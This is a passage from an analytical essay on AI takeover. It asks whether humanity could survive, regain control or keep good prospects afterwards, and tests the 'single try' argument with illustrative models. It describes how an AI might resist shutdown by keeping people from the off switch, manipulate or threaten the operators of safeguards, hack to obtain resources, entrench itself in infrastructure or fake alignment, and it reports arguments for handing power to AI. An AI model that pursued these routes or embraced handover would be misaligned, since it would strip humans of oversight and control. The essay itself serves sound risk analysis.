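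None of this work shows that recovery from a contested period is likely. Gruetzemacher leaves out detection and says little about international coordination, though a rogue AI running in many countries would be beyond the reach of any single government. Gruetzemacher, both RAND teams, and Sienicki and Sienicki agree most strongly that people should build the capacity to respond before a crisis, since they may not be able to build it during one.

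### After a completed takeover

Gruetzemacher's response plan ends at the point where regaining control becomes impossible, but a completed takeover might not reach that point immediately. AI systems might hold all the power and still need people to mine metals, repair power lines and build computer chips. As long as they did, people could strike or sabotage the work, much as they have under human rulers. *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that even the worst societies in history relied on people, who therefore kept some influence, and that those societies eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs.

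Once AI systems ran production themselves, a strike would no longer disrupt them, but it might hurt the strikers, who would by then depend on the AI systems for food and medicine. In the quiet takeover, most people might also be too comfortable to risk their lives to regain control. A rebellion would become even harder as the AI systems improved and people forgot how to run things without them.

Unlike occupied France, a world conquered by AI would have no outside allies, except perhaps AI systems that had taken no part in the takeover. People might also get a chance to regain control if the ruling AI systems broke down or fought one another. But a war between AI systems could kill the survivors, and a breakdown would help only those who could feed themselves without AI.

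Physical safeguards could make a takeover harder to complete. Gruetzemacher suggests robots that stop working unless infrastructure under human control regularly renews their authorisation, and power stations that people can always shut down by hand. Engineers would have to build these limits into the hardware so that no software could override them. If enough of these safeguards survived, people would still hold some power, and the situation would remain contested. However, an AI that could not override the safeguards might still persuade or threaten the people who operate them. Gruetzemacher accepts that manipulation would remain a danger and need separate countermeasures.

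No evidence shows how long any of these routes would remain available. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* reviewed 19 studies of AI systems available up to mid-2025 and judged a loss of control only "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the quality of the evidence rather than a probability. It also warns that people may not be able to detect the most severe incidents or recover from them. The studies examined abilities and tendencies that might lead to a loss of control, so even much better studies of this kind would not settle whether people could reverse a takeover.

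### A race against entrenchment

A simple model shows why the speed of entrenchment matters so much. The numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose people regain control at a yearly rate that starts at *r* and decays at rate *k* as AI systems secure their position, so that after *t* years the rate is r × exp(−kt). Adding up this rate over all future years gives r/k, and the chance of ever regaining control is

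1 − exp(−r/k).

A society with r = 0.5 and k = 1 has a 39 percent chance of ever regaining control. A society with the same starting rate but k = 0.1 has a 99 percent chance, even though both are in the same position on the first day.

Over all of time, people have the same total chance of regaining control as they would from 1/k years at the starting rate. That is one year under fast entrenchment (k = 1) and ten years under slow entrenchment (k = 0.1). In the fast case, nearly all of the 39 percent chance comes from the first three years. Because only the ratio of the starting rate to k matters, doubling the starting rate helps exactly as much as halving the speed of entrenchment. Either would raise the 39 percent to 63 percent.

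In the model, the rate falls smoothly towards zero, but this assumption may be wrong. If the rate levelled off at one in a thousand per year, because AI systems always had some small chance of breaking down, survivors who missed the early opportunities would wait about a thousand years on average. For anyone alive at the time of the takeover, that would be little different from losing control permanently.

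The rate could also drop suddenly, for example on the day AI systems opened their first fully automated chip factory. An estimate of how long recovery would remain possible would therefore need to consider such events as well as the general pace of AI progress.

### When no moment calls for recovery

The model measures time from when people begin trying to regain control. If they lose control gradually, they may not begin for decades. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that governments, economies and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because they need human work to function. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60 percent of national output for over a century. If AI systems did the work instead, companies and states would have less reason to care what people wanted. A state funded by taxes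 on AI profits, for instance, would have little incentive to represent its citizens.

People can lose control without anyone seizing power. Companies replace their staff with AI because their competitors have done so, and those that refuse lose business. Young people stop learning skills that they expect AI to take over, which makes the change harder to reverse even before it is complete. Companies that profit from automation can spend some of the money on influencing politicians and public opinion, which weakens the usual remedies as the problem grows. Meanwhile the economy may be booming and most people may be better off, so they might never face an emergency that makes them take back control.

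Plans based on incident response are poorly suited to a gradual loss of control. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast, for accidental losses of control, and counts gradual disempowerment as one of these. Circuit breakers suit a sudden cascade of errors, but a slow loss may never cross the threshold that trips them. By the time anyone considered triggering one by hand, hospitals and food supplies might depend on the systems it would disconnect. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that loss of control is most likely to emerge gradually. At the fifth level of its scale of warning signs, corrective measures no longer work, so such a scale is useful only if people act at the lower levels.

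Adding a delay to the illustrative model shows that slow entrenchment gives people a good chance of regaining control only if they start early. With r = 0.5 and k = 0.1, people who start at once have a 99 percent chance. If they wait while AI systems become entrenched at the same pace, the chance falls to 49 percent after 20 years and 22 percent after 30.

Some organisations have reversed course in time. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes how the payments company Klarna slowed its hiring after introducing an AI assistant that it said did the work of 700 customer service agents. Service quality fell, especially in unusual cases, and the chief executive admitted that the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire staff. The paper recommends that organisations give AI systems responsibility in small, reversible steps and retreat when a system performs worse than what it replaced.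 This advice is sensible, but it would not trigger a retreat in the process described in *Gradual Disempowerment*, in which AI systems take over because they do the work better.

People have also reversed slow damage on a global scale. When scientists discovered that certain chemicals were thinning the ozone layer, governments banned them, and the layer began to recover. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* uses this as an example of humanity noticing a problem, deciding what to do and doing it. This is a fair reason for hope, since a gradual loss of control would leave more time for warnings than a sudden takeover. But growing dependence on AI, unlike ozone loss, could weaken governments' ability to act and their reasons for doing so. *Gradual Disempowerment* proposes ways to slow the process, including measuring how much influence people still have, but concedes that nobody has a concrete, plausible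 plan for stopping it.

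## Whether good prospects depend on human control

An AI failure after which humans never regain control does not necessarily ruin humanity's long-run prospects, because the survivors might still live in a world with a good future. Keeping control throughout does not guarantee good prospects either, since people might ruin the future themselves.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models growth under very advanced AI, treats takeover and extinction separately. In its usage, AI has taken over once it makes the high-level managerial, political and military decisions, even if people handed these over willingly. What follows depends on whether the AI cares about human flourishing, understands what that involves, and can correct its understanding as it learns more. If m(t) is the rate at which people risk extinction t years after the takeover, their chance of surviving that long is

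M(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ m(s) ds).

At a constant extinction risk of one in a thousand per year, humanity would last 1,000 years on average. If the risk fell over time so that the chance of surviving t years was 1/(1 + t), extinction would still be certain eventually, but the average lifespan would be infinite. Humanity would die out within the first year in half of these worlds, and the average would be infinite only because a few worlds lasted extremely long. The average lifespan can therefore be long even when the chance of surviving the takeover itself is poor.

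### Heirs that are not human

Some people think a future without humans could also be good. Richard Sutton, who pioneered training AI by reward, compares AI systems to children. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reproduces remarks he made to the Wall Street Journal, in which he asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When the interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AI systems wiping out humanity, he replied that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

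At a party in 2015, Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly called digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* repeats the story from Tegmark's *Life 3.0*. It also quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who thinks that few people hold such beliefs but that those few are very influential.

Other defenders of AI successors set conditions. According to a report that the Center for Genetics and Society republished, the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella wants developers to aim for a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and wise that people would gladly let it decide the future of life in their place. The philosophers Lavazza and Vilaça would create AI successors to preserve something of human values in case the Earth became uninhabitable, but reject creating them to hasten human extinction. Erler's commentary,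 *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, describes their proposal as a kind of insurance policy. These conditions matter after an AI failure because an AI that had killed everyone in pursuit of a badly specified goal could meet Faggella's standard only by luck.

Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the usual label for these positions hides a related view. Many people who reject replacement by AI still want "posthumans" to replace biological humans, as long as the posthumans are transformed versions of existing people, such as uploaded minds.

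### Would AI successors make a good future?

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the successor views in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, another online supplement to their book. They say they care about minds in general, including minds that run on transistors and have values very unlike ours. They want humanity to build superintelligence one day, and would regard a future locked into twenty-first-century values as dystopian. They consider the killing of humanity a tragedy in its own right, but much of their reply is a forecast that a superintelligence built in a hurry might not be conscious, and that even a conscious one would probably not want to fill the universe with flourishing minds.

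Soares illustrates this with a parable. An AI burns every human for fuel, does the same to young alien civilisations, and then fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows. The puppets never say the same thing twice, so the result is extremely complex, but no one is there to watch. The AI never had feelings and has long since taken itself apart. Soares aims the parable at engineers who hope an AI with complicated goals will create something worthwhile.

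Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that someone who wants a universe with many kinds of mind should be especially reluctant to give absolute power to one of them. Most possible minds would not value diversity, and one that didn't would use up the resources other civilisations needed. This argument is a good answer to anyone who expects intelligence alone to produce a good future. It is weaker against someone who thinks that training on human writing gives AI systems roughly human concerns, because the minds developers build are not a random sample of possible minds.

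Nina Panickssery's *Why I am not a successionist* makes a different objection, which applies even if AI turns out well. She compares the evolution of humans from apes with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat. The llamas become very clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. She would rather have human descendants spread through space more slowly, and with less total wellbeing, than have a better AI civilisation replace them. She would still favour trying to build a worthy successor if extinction were nearly inevitable.

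### Benevolent rule over living people

AI rule has more defenders when humans survive. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AI could become wiser and more virtuous than people and make decisions much faster. Societies have often made serious moral errors, and the next might be mistreating digital minds, which could vastly outnumber humans. An AI that reflected carefully on ethics might avoid this error, while human voters might not even consider the issue. Under one compromise in the essay, people would keep the solar system and a large share of resources, and AI would decide what to do with the rest of the cosmos.

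The essay argues that before handing most decisions to an AI, people should have strong evidence that it is not scheming, is good at philosophy, has coherent preferences and remains willing to revise its values. The AI should also have proved itself on smaller decisions, such as those involved in running a company. An AI that seized power would have met none of these conditions, so the essay gives little reason for optimism after a takeover.

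Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, attributes a similar position to the writer Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose its own direction if people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. She doubts that anyone could establish this, and asks what democracy would mean in such a world and when most of humanity would have consented to it. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40 percent of the AI safety community supports a handover. This estimate is one observer's impression of a small community. Williams describes the idea as extremely unpopular with the public.

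Senior people at AI companies have distanced themselves from handing control to AI. Barak, for example, wants people to stay in control, using monitoring and aligned AI to keep misaligned AI below a dangerous level. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, replies that nobody has a stable plan for superintelligence that avoids a handover, and that the only better alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligence.

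### What people would lose

Bales leaves open whether every form of human disempowerment would be undesirable. On his analysis, having power over someone does not always disempower them. A basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, but does so with the players' consent and for their benefit. An AI that had taken over to pursue its own goals would not be ruling for people's benefit, though they might benefit anyway. Philosophical accounts differ on whether this would still be domination, so two people could agree about every detail of life after a quiet takeover and disagree about whether the people living under it were oppressed.

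How much else people lost would depend on how far the AI's goals reached. An AI that only wanted to complete limited tasks would have little reason to steer civilisation. One with goals that spanned vast distances and times might take the resources people need to live decently. Bales also describes a middle range of capability, in which AI is strong enough to overpower people but still needs their work or fears their resistance. An AI that grew beyond this range might leave people alone, so some forms of oppression could end without a rebellion. Force might also be riskier for it than trade, especially if people had other AI systems on their side. Bales considers the assumptions behind the most radical forms of disempowerment speculative.

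In one of his scenarios, humanity keeps most of the Earth's resources and runs a flourishing society there, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. The AI systems might care slightly about people, or people might have weapons destructive enough to deter an attack. People would govern their own affairs but have no say in nearly everything that happened afterwards.

### A comfortable life on a tiny share

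Vladimir Nesov, in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, thinks humanity will likely survive but AI will keep almost all resources, if AI development continues on its present course and soon produces AI that can advance technology without human help. People would live as well as their small share of resources allowed. If that share were one galaxy, it would be one of about four billion that are reachable.

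Nesov argues that humans would have good living conditions because their situation would differ from that of farm animals. People treat farm animals badly because cheap meat requires it, but a mature superintelligence would have no use for humans and so would gain nothing by making them suffer. It would still need some motive to spare them. Nesov suggests that training on human writing might supply one, similar to most people's reluctance to let an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it were safe and took trivial resources. The evidence for such a motive is as disputed here as in estimates of deaths from a takeover.

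One commenter replied that the balance would be very fragile, because people would die out if AI valued them slightly less and would share real power if it valued them slightly more. Another pointed out that an impatient AI might convert the biosphere into computers before protecting anyone. Nesov accepted that a particularly stingy AI could let everyone die and later recreate humanity from genetic data and internet archives. He counted this as preserving the future of humanity, though everyone now alive would die. In this rare case, extinction might not be permanent, since AI systems could reverse it even though people could not.

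Life on a tiny share would clearly count as recovery in the sense of survival. People would not have regained control, even if they ran their own towns and parliaments, because they could not stop or replace the AI systems that held power over everything around them. Their share would last only as long as those systems allowed it. Nesov thinks even a minimal concern for people could last indefinitely if the AI systems were competent enough to keep their own values from drifting.

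For long-run prospects, the answer depends on how much value extra resources can create. Someone who thinks twice as many galaxies full of happy people would be twice as good must conclude that humanity had lost almost everything, while someone who thinks a few billion excellent lives, continuing for as long as the stars shine, would be close to the best anyone could reasonably want may see only a small loss. Bales similarly asks whether morality is "insatiable" and requires people to devote vast resources to it wherever possible. Nesov considers the loss serious because, with so little matter, no human mind could grow to match the strongest AI systems, and the small share would run out in the very distant future, limiting how long people and their civilisation could last. He would rather humanity waited, even for 1,000 years, than accepted this outcome within ten.

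### Enormous losses with control kept

The survived disaster, in which an AI system kills a third of humanity before engineers shut it down, raises the opposite possibility. It would leave about 5.5 billion people, roughly the world's population in the early 1990s. If 99 percent of people died instead, the remaining 80 million or so could grow back to eight billion in about 460 years, assuming steady growth of 1 percent a year. That would be a very long time for the survivors but a tiny fraction of the billion years Parfit had in mind.

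Survivors would also need to rebuild farming, industry and science, which would be harder than regrowing the population. The little research on this question gives more reason for optimism than many people would expect. In a 2020 analysis, Luisa Rodriguez judged extinction within about a generation to be fairly unlikely even after a catastrophe that killed 99.99 percent of people, damaged infrastructure and temporarily changed the climate. MacAskill was similarly hopeful about long-run recovery in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), though he worried, like Bostrom, that survivors might lack the easily reached fossil fuels that powered the first industrial revolution.

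The historical evidence for this optimism has limits. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people, and European civilisation continued, but medieval villages could feed themselves without electricity or global trade. Hiroshima regained its population within a little over a decade, but it could draw on the rest of Japan. No society has had to recover from the collapse of every industrial economy at once. Recovery might also fail if a disease or a poisoned climate outlasted the AI that caused it.

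Survivors might also have lost the ability to reproduce. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that extinction would then depend on whether biology or technology offered another way to have children. These survivors could have complete control over their AI systems and still have only a few decades to find such a way.

### Tyrants with obedient AI

A human dictatorship could do lasting damage even if there were no disaster and every AI followed instructions. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes one route, in which a government or company gets so far ahead in using AI to improve AI that its lead keeps growing, rivals can no longer catch up, and it maintains an unassailable world order.

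A dictator with an obedient AI army and enough automation would need far less cooperation from people than dictators usually do. The dictator could also instruct the AI systems to serve a chosen successor, so the dictator's death would not necessarily create an opportunity for change. Better methods of making AI obey its owners would therefore make this kind of regime more practical, even as they reduced the risk of an AI takeover.

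*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) counts a stable global totalitarian regime, in which a few humans would still be in control, among the great challenges of rapid AI progress. It does so even if a successful revolution remained possible but very unlikely. It gives the same reason as Cotton-Barratt and Ord, that most of the future's expected value would already be gone.

A human tyrant might share more of our values than a misaligned AI would, and could make billions of people comfortable with a tiny share of the available resources. But Nesov's contrast with farm animals suggests that people could be worse off under a human ruler than under an indifferent AI that left them alone. An AI with no use for people has no reason to mistreat them, whereas a human ruler may want obedience, flattery or people to punish.

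Bentham's Bulldog proposes two precautions. Governments could forbid AI systems that narrowly serve one company or state from gaining too much power, and build the most influential systems through an international project. Alternatively, people could let several different AI systems make decisions, but only where the systems agreed. Both precautions would have to be in place before anyone had an overwhelming lead, and both require today's most powerful governments and companies to limit themselves. After a serious AI failure, an emergency government controlling the last trustworthy systems might be even less willing to do so.

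### Free people and mediocre futures

Even without a tyrant, surviving and staying in control may not be enough for a good future. In the 2025 essay series *Better Futures*, MacAskill separates the chance that humanity survives from how good the future would be if it did. Suppose the chance of survival is 80 percent, but a surviving civilisation would on average achieve only 10 percent of the value of the best possible future. The expected value is then 8 percent of the best possible. Making survival certain would raise this to 10 percent, while doubling the quality of the future would raise it to 16 percent.

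The future's quality could be so low because a very good future may require people to get many separate things right, including how to treat digital minds, how to divide up outer space and which kinds of life to create. If each of five independent mistakes halved the value of the future, a civilisation that made all five would keep about 3 percent of it, and its citizens might still think that things were going very well. Free elections would not prevent this if most voters shared the mistakes.

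Bentham's Bulldog takes the argument further, guessing that a world which optimised for a compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of the best world. A world that people ran in the usual unguided way would have less than a tenth of that, or under 1 percent of the best. These guesses depend on very large gains from using distant galaxies well. MacAskill's later work with Assadi leaves more room for futures of middling value. His argument also doesn't imply that people should hand over control, since they might do better by keeping it and taking much longer to decide what to do with the universe.

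### Disagreements that evidence could and could not settle

Some of these disputes are largely about facts, so better evidence could change people's views on whether AI systems would keep promises to humans, whether an AI-backed dictatorship would last, and whether survivors could restart industry without easily accessible coal. Research might also clarify whether AI systems have experiences, though part of that question is philosophical.

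Strong evidence that AI successors would be conscious, happy and tolerant of other civilisations would remove much of Yudkowsky and Soares's case against the successor views, though not their objection to killing people. It would do very little to change Panickssery's mind, because the llamas in her example are already good. Similarly, proof that an AI ruler was perfectly benevolent would meet Bentham's Bulldog's main condition for a handover, but it would not resolve Teslo's concern about self-government.

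People who agree about what two futures would contain can still rank them in opposite orders if they hold different views about population ethics. On the total view, adding a happy life always makes the world better, so the best future may contain enormous numbers of people whose lives are only slightly good. Critical-level views hold that an extra life improves the world only if it goes better than some threshold. Bentham's Bulldog points out that on these views, the total view's ideal future might be worse than nothing. Even if an AI predicted both futures perfectly, its predictions would not show which one people should prefer.

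Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, asks who "us" refers to when philosophers warn that AI may kill us all, and what would exclude superintelligent AI from it. The case for human control may also depend on whether AI systems with moral status already exist. Bales suggests that if they did, and greatly outnumbered humans, it might be just for them to have most of the influence. It would not follow that people should create them.

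## Which meaning the claim of a single try needs

The full argument for a single try has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI will reach a point at which it could defeat humanity if it tried.
2. Nobody can fully test beforehand whether AI will be safe at that point.
3. A failure at that point cannot be followed by another attempt.
4. So the first attempt at that point must succeed.

The claim depends mainly on premise 3. If a failure rules out another attempt, people can succeed only on the first try, however much testing they have done. Premise 1 is that people will face such an attempt, and premise 2 is that they will face it without knowing whether they are ready.

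Premise 2 can also be separated from the rest. Carlsmith's example is the Moon landing, which succeeded at the first attempt because people could practise beforehand in similar situations with less at stake. He thinks the core worry about AI is that developers can't practise in this way. But someone could doubt this and still agree that there will be only one try.

The three senses of recovery therefore matter mainly to premise 3. Here, a failure means that AI systems able to defeat humanity take over. Another attempt would require living people who could build a different AI and replace the failed one with it.

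### Three versions of premise 3

| Sense of recovery | What premise 3 becomes | Would it rule out another attempt? |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | After a failure, nobody is left alive | Yes |
| Regaining control | After a failure, people can never again stop, correct or replace the AI systems in power | Yes, apart from some unusual cases |
| Long-run prospects | After a failure, a good future is permanently out of reach | Not by itself |

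The survival version is enough for the argument, but it is hard to defend because one lasting group of survivors anywhere would refute it. On Greenblatt's estimate for Redwood Research, most takeovers would leave some survivors. But if those survivors were powerless, the first attempt would still have been the only one, so the argument does not need the claim that everyone dies.

One version of the argument already relies on the control sense of recovery. *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Barnes, 2024) introduces a guide for donors from the charity Founders Pledge. In the full guide, the first try must succeed because people and the AI would compete over the off switch. People would shut down an AI that misbehaved, so the AI would try to stop them first. It could do so by killing everyone, but any other reliable way of keeping people from the switch would also work.

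The control version covers both extinction and permanent loss of control that humanity survives. Apollo Research points out that the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", read literally, could describe a world with nobody left to regain it. Extinction is one way of losing control for good, so it is sufficient for the argument but not necessary.

Two commenters under *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* came close to this view. Both closely tied people's ability to stop the AI to whether they would get another try, but they disagreed about terminology. One wanted to treat "abortability", meaning whether people could still stop the AI's growth if they tried, as a separate feature of a critical try. The other replied that a try people can abort isn't critical, because they would abort it when it started to go badly, and that a try that goes wrong too suddenly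 or silently for that was never abortable.

Another reader explained Yudkowsky's three historical examples in terms of control theory, in which a system is lost if it drifts off course faster than anyone can correct it.

The prospects sense of recovery doesn't support the claim of a single try. Suppose AI systems take over, launch probes to claim most of the galaxies within reach, and then break down on Earth, where people regain control after ten years. If those galaxies held most of what humanity could have achieved, most of its prospects are gone. But people can still build another AI, and they now know much more about what can go wrong. Conversely, a benevolent AI ruler might give people a good future but never let them replace that AI. The loss of prospects therefore gives people reason to dread a failure without explaining why they couldn't try again.

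The control version still needs evidence that people could not intervene once a superintelligence existed. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers four ways they might: withholding resources that the AI needs from humans, stopping short of automating the whole economy, denying the AI access to weapons of mass destruction, or shutting it down. The paper finds none of these promising. A superintelligence would probably find ways to get resources without human help, could manipulate existing economic systems, and could use hacking to get whatever people withheld. It might also embed itself so deeply in power grids and financial networks that shutting it down would cause widespread disruption.

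This is plausible, but much of it follows from assuming that a superintelligence would be extremely capable. The point about power grids is also weaker than premise 3 requires, since a shutdown could cause widespread disruption and still be possible. People who had already lost control might accept that disruption.

### Trying to break the control version

An AI could seize power, learn that people object, and offer to give the power back. People would have lost control in the sense that they couldn't force the AI to do so, but they would get another attempt if it kept its word.

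This case is less damaging than it seems, and *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) helps to explain why. The paper examines how a superintelligence could be corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown. It might be unable to resist, or its design might contain limits it could not get round. It might value accepting constraints, or conclude from its own reasoning that it should accept them, for example because people's trust was useful to it. An AI that has just taken over was clearly able to resist, and no built-in limit stopped it. If it still returns power, it must have fairly good motives, so its developers partly succeeded at alignment, whether by skill or luck.

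The benign AI is a problem for the control version only if that version is carelessly worded. The test should be whether people can in practice replace the AI, with or without its permission. They still can while the AI keeps its offer open, though they would be wise to accept quickly, since the offer would end if the AI's motives for making it changed.

A harder case is an AI that people can never correct but that does not stand in their way. Suppose a group of AI systems escapes, moves its industry to the asteroid belt and ignores the Earth. People have permanently lost control over the most powerful AI systems, but they can still build a safe one. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without having direct control over AI. This could be such a case, at least until the departed systems wanted something from the Earth. The scenario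 is unlikely if Soares is right that an AI would not tolerate people who could build a rival. But if it did happen, another attempt would require the freedom to build and use a different AI, not control over the ones that escaped.

After a collapse, by contrast, people might be unable to try again even though no AI rules them. Suppose a failed takeover destroys the world's industry and the computers the AI ran on. The survivors control everything that is left, but if they can never rebuild an industry capable of making advanced computers, they can't try again. Sienicki and Sienicki treat irreversible collapse as a separate endpoint from extinction and permanent disempowerment, and premise 3 has to allow for all three.

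If the survivors rebuild in 500 years, premise 3 is false, because there will be another attempt. But nobody alive at the time of the failure will see it, and it may not be better informed. A second try is useful mostly because of what people learned from the first. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay observed that someone whose startup is failing can keep going, but may have run out of money and lost the trust of investors and customers. The survivors' descendants could be even worse off if the records of the first attempt were lost, because they might make the same mistake again.

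Lasting damage is easier to classify. If people regain control of a poisoned and depopulated planet but are now too few or too poor to build advanced AI, the failure was final and belongs with the collapses. If they can still build it, they have a second attempt, even though they make it in a terrible world.

Premise 3 can still hold in these cases if it is reworded to say that, after a failure, people will never again be free and able to build a different AI and use it instead of the failed one. Extinction, permanent disempowerment or permanent collapse would each be enough to make this true. Where people are alive and AI systems hold power, the reworded premise amounts to a lasting loss of control. The candidate answer therefore holds for takeovers, but it needs an exception for AI that leaves people alone and an addition to cover collapse.

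### How the premise becomes trivial

The choice of definition alone can make premise 3 true. Carlsmith points out that any action is a "critical try" in some sense if it relies on an assumption that would be disastrous if false. Someone who sips from a bottle of water assumes it contains no deadly poison, and if they are wrong, they will never learn from the mistake. People drink bottled water anyway, because the assumption is almost certainly true.

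He also observes that anyone who never wants a certain failure to happen, even a minor one such as an upset stomach, has to avoid it on the first try and every later one. Existential risks are, by definition, ones that nobody gets to learn from. A small experiment near a supervolcano would be a critical try if there were any chance that it could set off an eruption that killed everyone. There would be little to worry about if the evidence strongly suggested that it couldn't.

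*Why They Disagree* (2025), for example, breaks down a podcast appearance by the AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy into numbered premises. One is that existential risks allow no second chance, unlike problems in cybersecurity, where people can recover from mistakes. The paper labels this premise "factual", but the part about existential risks follows from the definition of the term, as does Bostrom's similar remark in 2002.

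The control version is just as empty if worded as "nobody can reverse a permanent loss of control". To be informative, premise 3 must start from an event that people might conceivably reverse, such as a takeover, and claim that they could not. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, evidence for one step towards an existential outcome does not automatically support the whole pathway. So evidence that AI could win power does not by itself show that it could keep it.

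Even an informative premise 3 doesn't show how hard success would be. Carlsmith supposes that the chance of an eruption is 10 percent because the evidence about the volcano is unclear. The experimenter may not need special skill, since every way of doing the experiment may be safe, or none may be. Similarly, developers might not know whether their AI is pretending to be aligned to gain power later. If training doesn't tend to produce such AI, they could succeed without having solved the problem. They would still have taken a frightening risk, because they could not have known this in advance.

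### First try, last try, every try

Matthew Barnett, commenting under Barnes's introduction in 2024, distinguished two possible meanings of the need to succeed on the "first try". It could mean that the first general AI system will kill everyone if it is misaligned. He expects this to be false, because the earliest general systems are too weak to disempower humanity. Developers will probably have many attempts at aligning such systems before AI becomes more powerful than the rest of humanity combined. It could also mean that nobody will be able to undo the widespread use of AI. He accepts that this may be true but thinks it is unremarkable, because nobody can roll back electricity or the internet either.

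Both objections are reasonable, but premise 3 differs from the claims he rejects. It concerns the first AI able to defeat humanity, which may come long after the first general AI, and it doesn't require anyone to die. It also concerns people's ability to correct a failure, which they might keep even if they could never give up the technology, just as a country that can't do without electricity can still replace a faulty power station.

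Barnett also anticipated part of this reply. He argued that if the "first try" just means the last system that people build before they lose power, "last try" would be a better name. He has a point about the name, but the try will be the last only if it fails. If it succeeds, more powerful systems will probably follow, and developers will have to get those right too.

Whether a critical try counts as a first is a matter of degree. One commenter under Yudkowsky's essay contrasted the first rocket to go into orbit with a flight to the International Space Station in a capsule identical to ten others that had already made the trip safely. The astronauts on the capsule flight would die if it failed, but its designers would have learned nearly everything they needed from the earlier flights. AI developers could get closer to this position by rehearsing in very similar conditions, if the AI could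 not tell the rehearsal from the real thing. Such rehearsals would weaken premise 2 but would not affect premise 3.

The conclusion of the argument may also ask for too little. Yampolskiy compares guaranteeing permanent safety to writing the most complex software ever with no bugs, and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. That would require success at every critical try, and steady improvement might not be enough. Suppose the chance of failure is 1/2 at the first critical try, 1/3 at the second, 1/4 at the third, and so on. The chance of getting through *n* tries is then

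1/(n + 1),

which is 1 percent after 99 tries and keeps falling towards zero. If the chances of failure fell faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, people would have a 50 percent chance of never failing at all.

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay asked whether an AI attempting a takeover would also have only one try. A particular AI might, but another reader doubted that a failed takeover would lead people to adopt lasting protections against later attempts. If that is right, people have to defeat every attempt, because a single success by any AI system would be enough.

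### A thousand takeovers

The number of failures that count as final depends on the meaning of recovery. Suppose 1,000 worlds each suffer an AI takeover. Greenblatt's estimate gives each a 25 percent chance of extinction. The other two figures are invented for illustration: survivors regain control in 10 percent of cases, and 15 percent of the cases in which they never do still have good long-run prospects.

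Everyone dies in 250 worlds, so 250 failures are final in the sense of survival. People survive in the other 750 worlds but regain control in only 75 of them. The remaining 675 worlds and the 250 extinctions make 925 failures final in the sense of control. About 101 of those 675 worlds keep good prospects anyway, so about 824 failures are final in the sense of prospects. This last figure assumes that prospects are good in every world where people regain control and in no world where everyone dies. People who would welcome AI successors might dispute the second assumption.

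The claim of a single try fits the control figure best. In the 101 or so worlds that keep good prospects under AI rule, people never get another try, although things turn out well by some standards. A count of lost prospects alone would omit these worlds, and a count of extinctions alone would omit both these and another 574 in which survivors have neither control nor good prospects.

In this example, 925 of the 1,000 failures are final in the sense of control, not all of them, so the strict claim that a failure *cannot* be followed by another attempt is false. Its defenders would have to say "very probably cannot" and conclude that the first attempt will very probably be the only one, which would still be alarming. But if half of the surviving worlds regained control, only 625 failures would be final in this sense, and it would be misleading to say that people get a single try.

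The general formulas make it easy to try other numbers. If *e* is the chance of extinction, *r* the chance that survivors regain control, and *g* the chance of good prospects where they don't, the share of failures that are final in the sense of control is

1 − (1 − e)r,

and the share that are final in the sense of prospects is

1 − (1 − e)(r + (1 − r)g).

### Whether the difference should change decisions

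In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt thinks that, on typical views, whether a takeover has a 10 or a 90 percent chance of causing extinction probably shouldn't greatly affect what people do.

The illustration partly supports Greenblatt. Raising the chance of extinction from 25 to 90 percent increases the number of failures in which humans permanently lose control only from 925 to 990. The increase is small because survivors rarely regain control in the illustration. If half of them did, the same change would raise the number from 625 to 950. Estimates of extinction therefore matter little to the single-shot premise only if survivors have little chance of regaining control, which is much less certain than Greenblatt's conclusion requires. These estimates also matter to anyone who cares about the deaths themselves.

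The choice of meaning has a larger effect on which preparations look worthwhile. The next table shows invented effects of three imaginary measures on the same 1,000 takeovers. Nobody knows what any of these measures would cost.

| Measure | Final by survival | Final by control | Final by prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 925 | 824 |
| Cut the chance of extinction from 25 to 15 percent | 150 | 915 | 800 |
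| Raise survivors' chance of regaining control from 10 to 20 percent | 250 | 850 | 760 |
| Prevent 100 of the takeovers | 225 | 833 | 741 |

Cutting the chance of extinction saves 100 worlds from dying out, but only ten more of them get another attempt. Improving survivors' chances of regaining control gives 75 more worlds another attempt without preventing any extinctions. Preventing takeovers helps in all three senses, and in this example it does more for control and for prospects than either of the other two measures.

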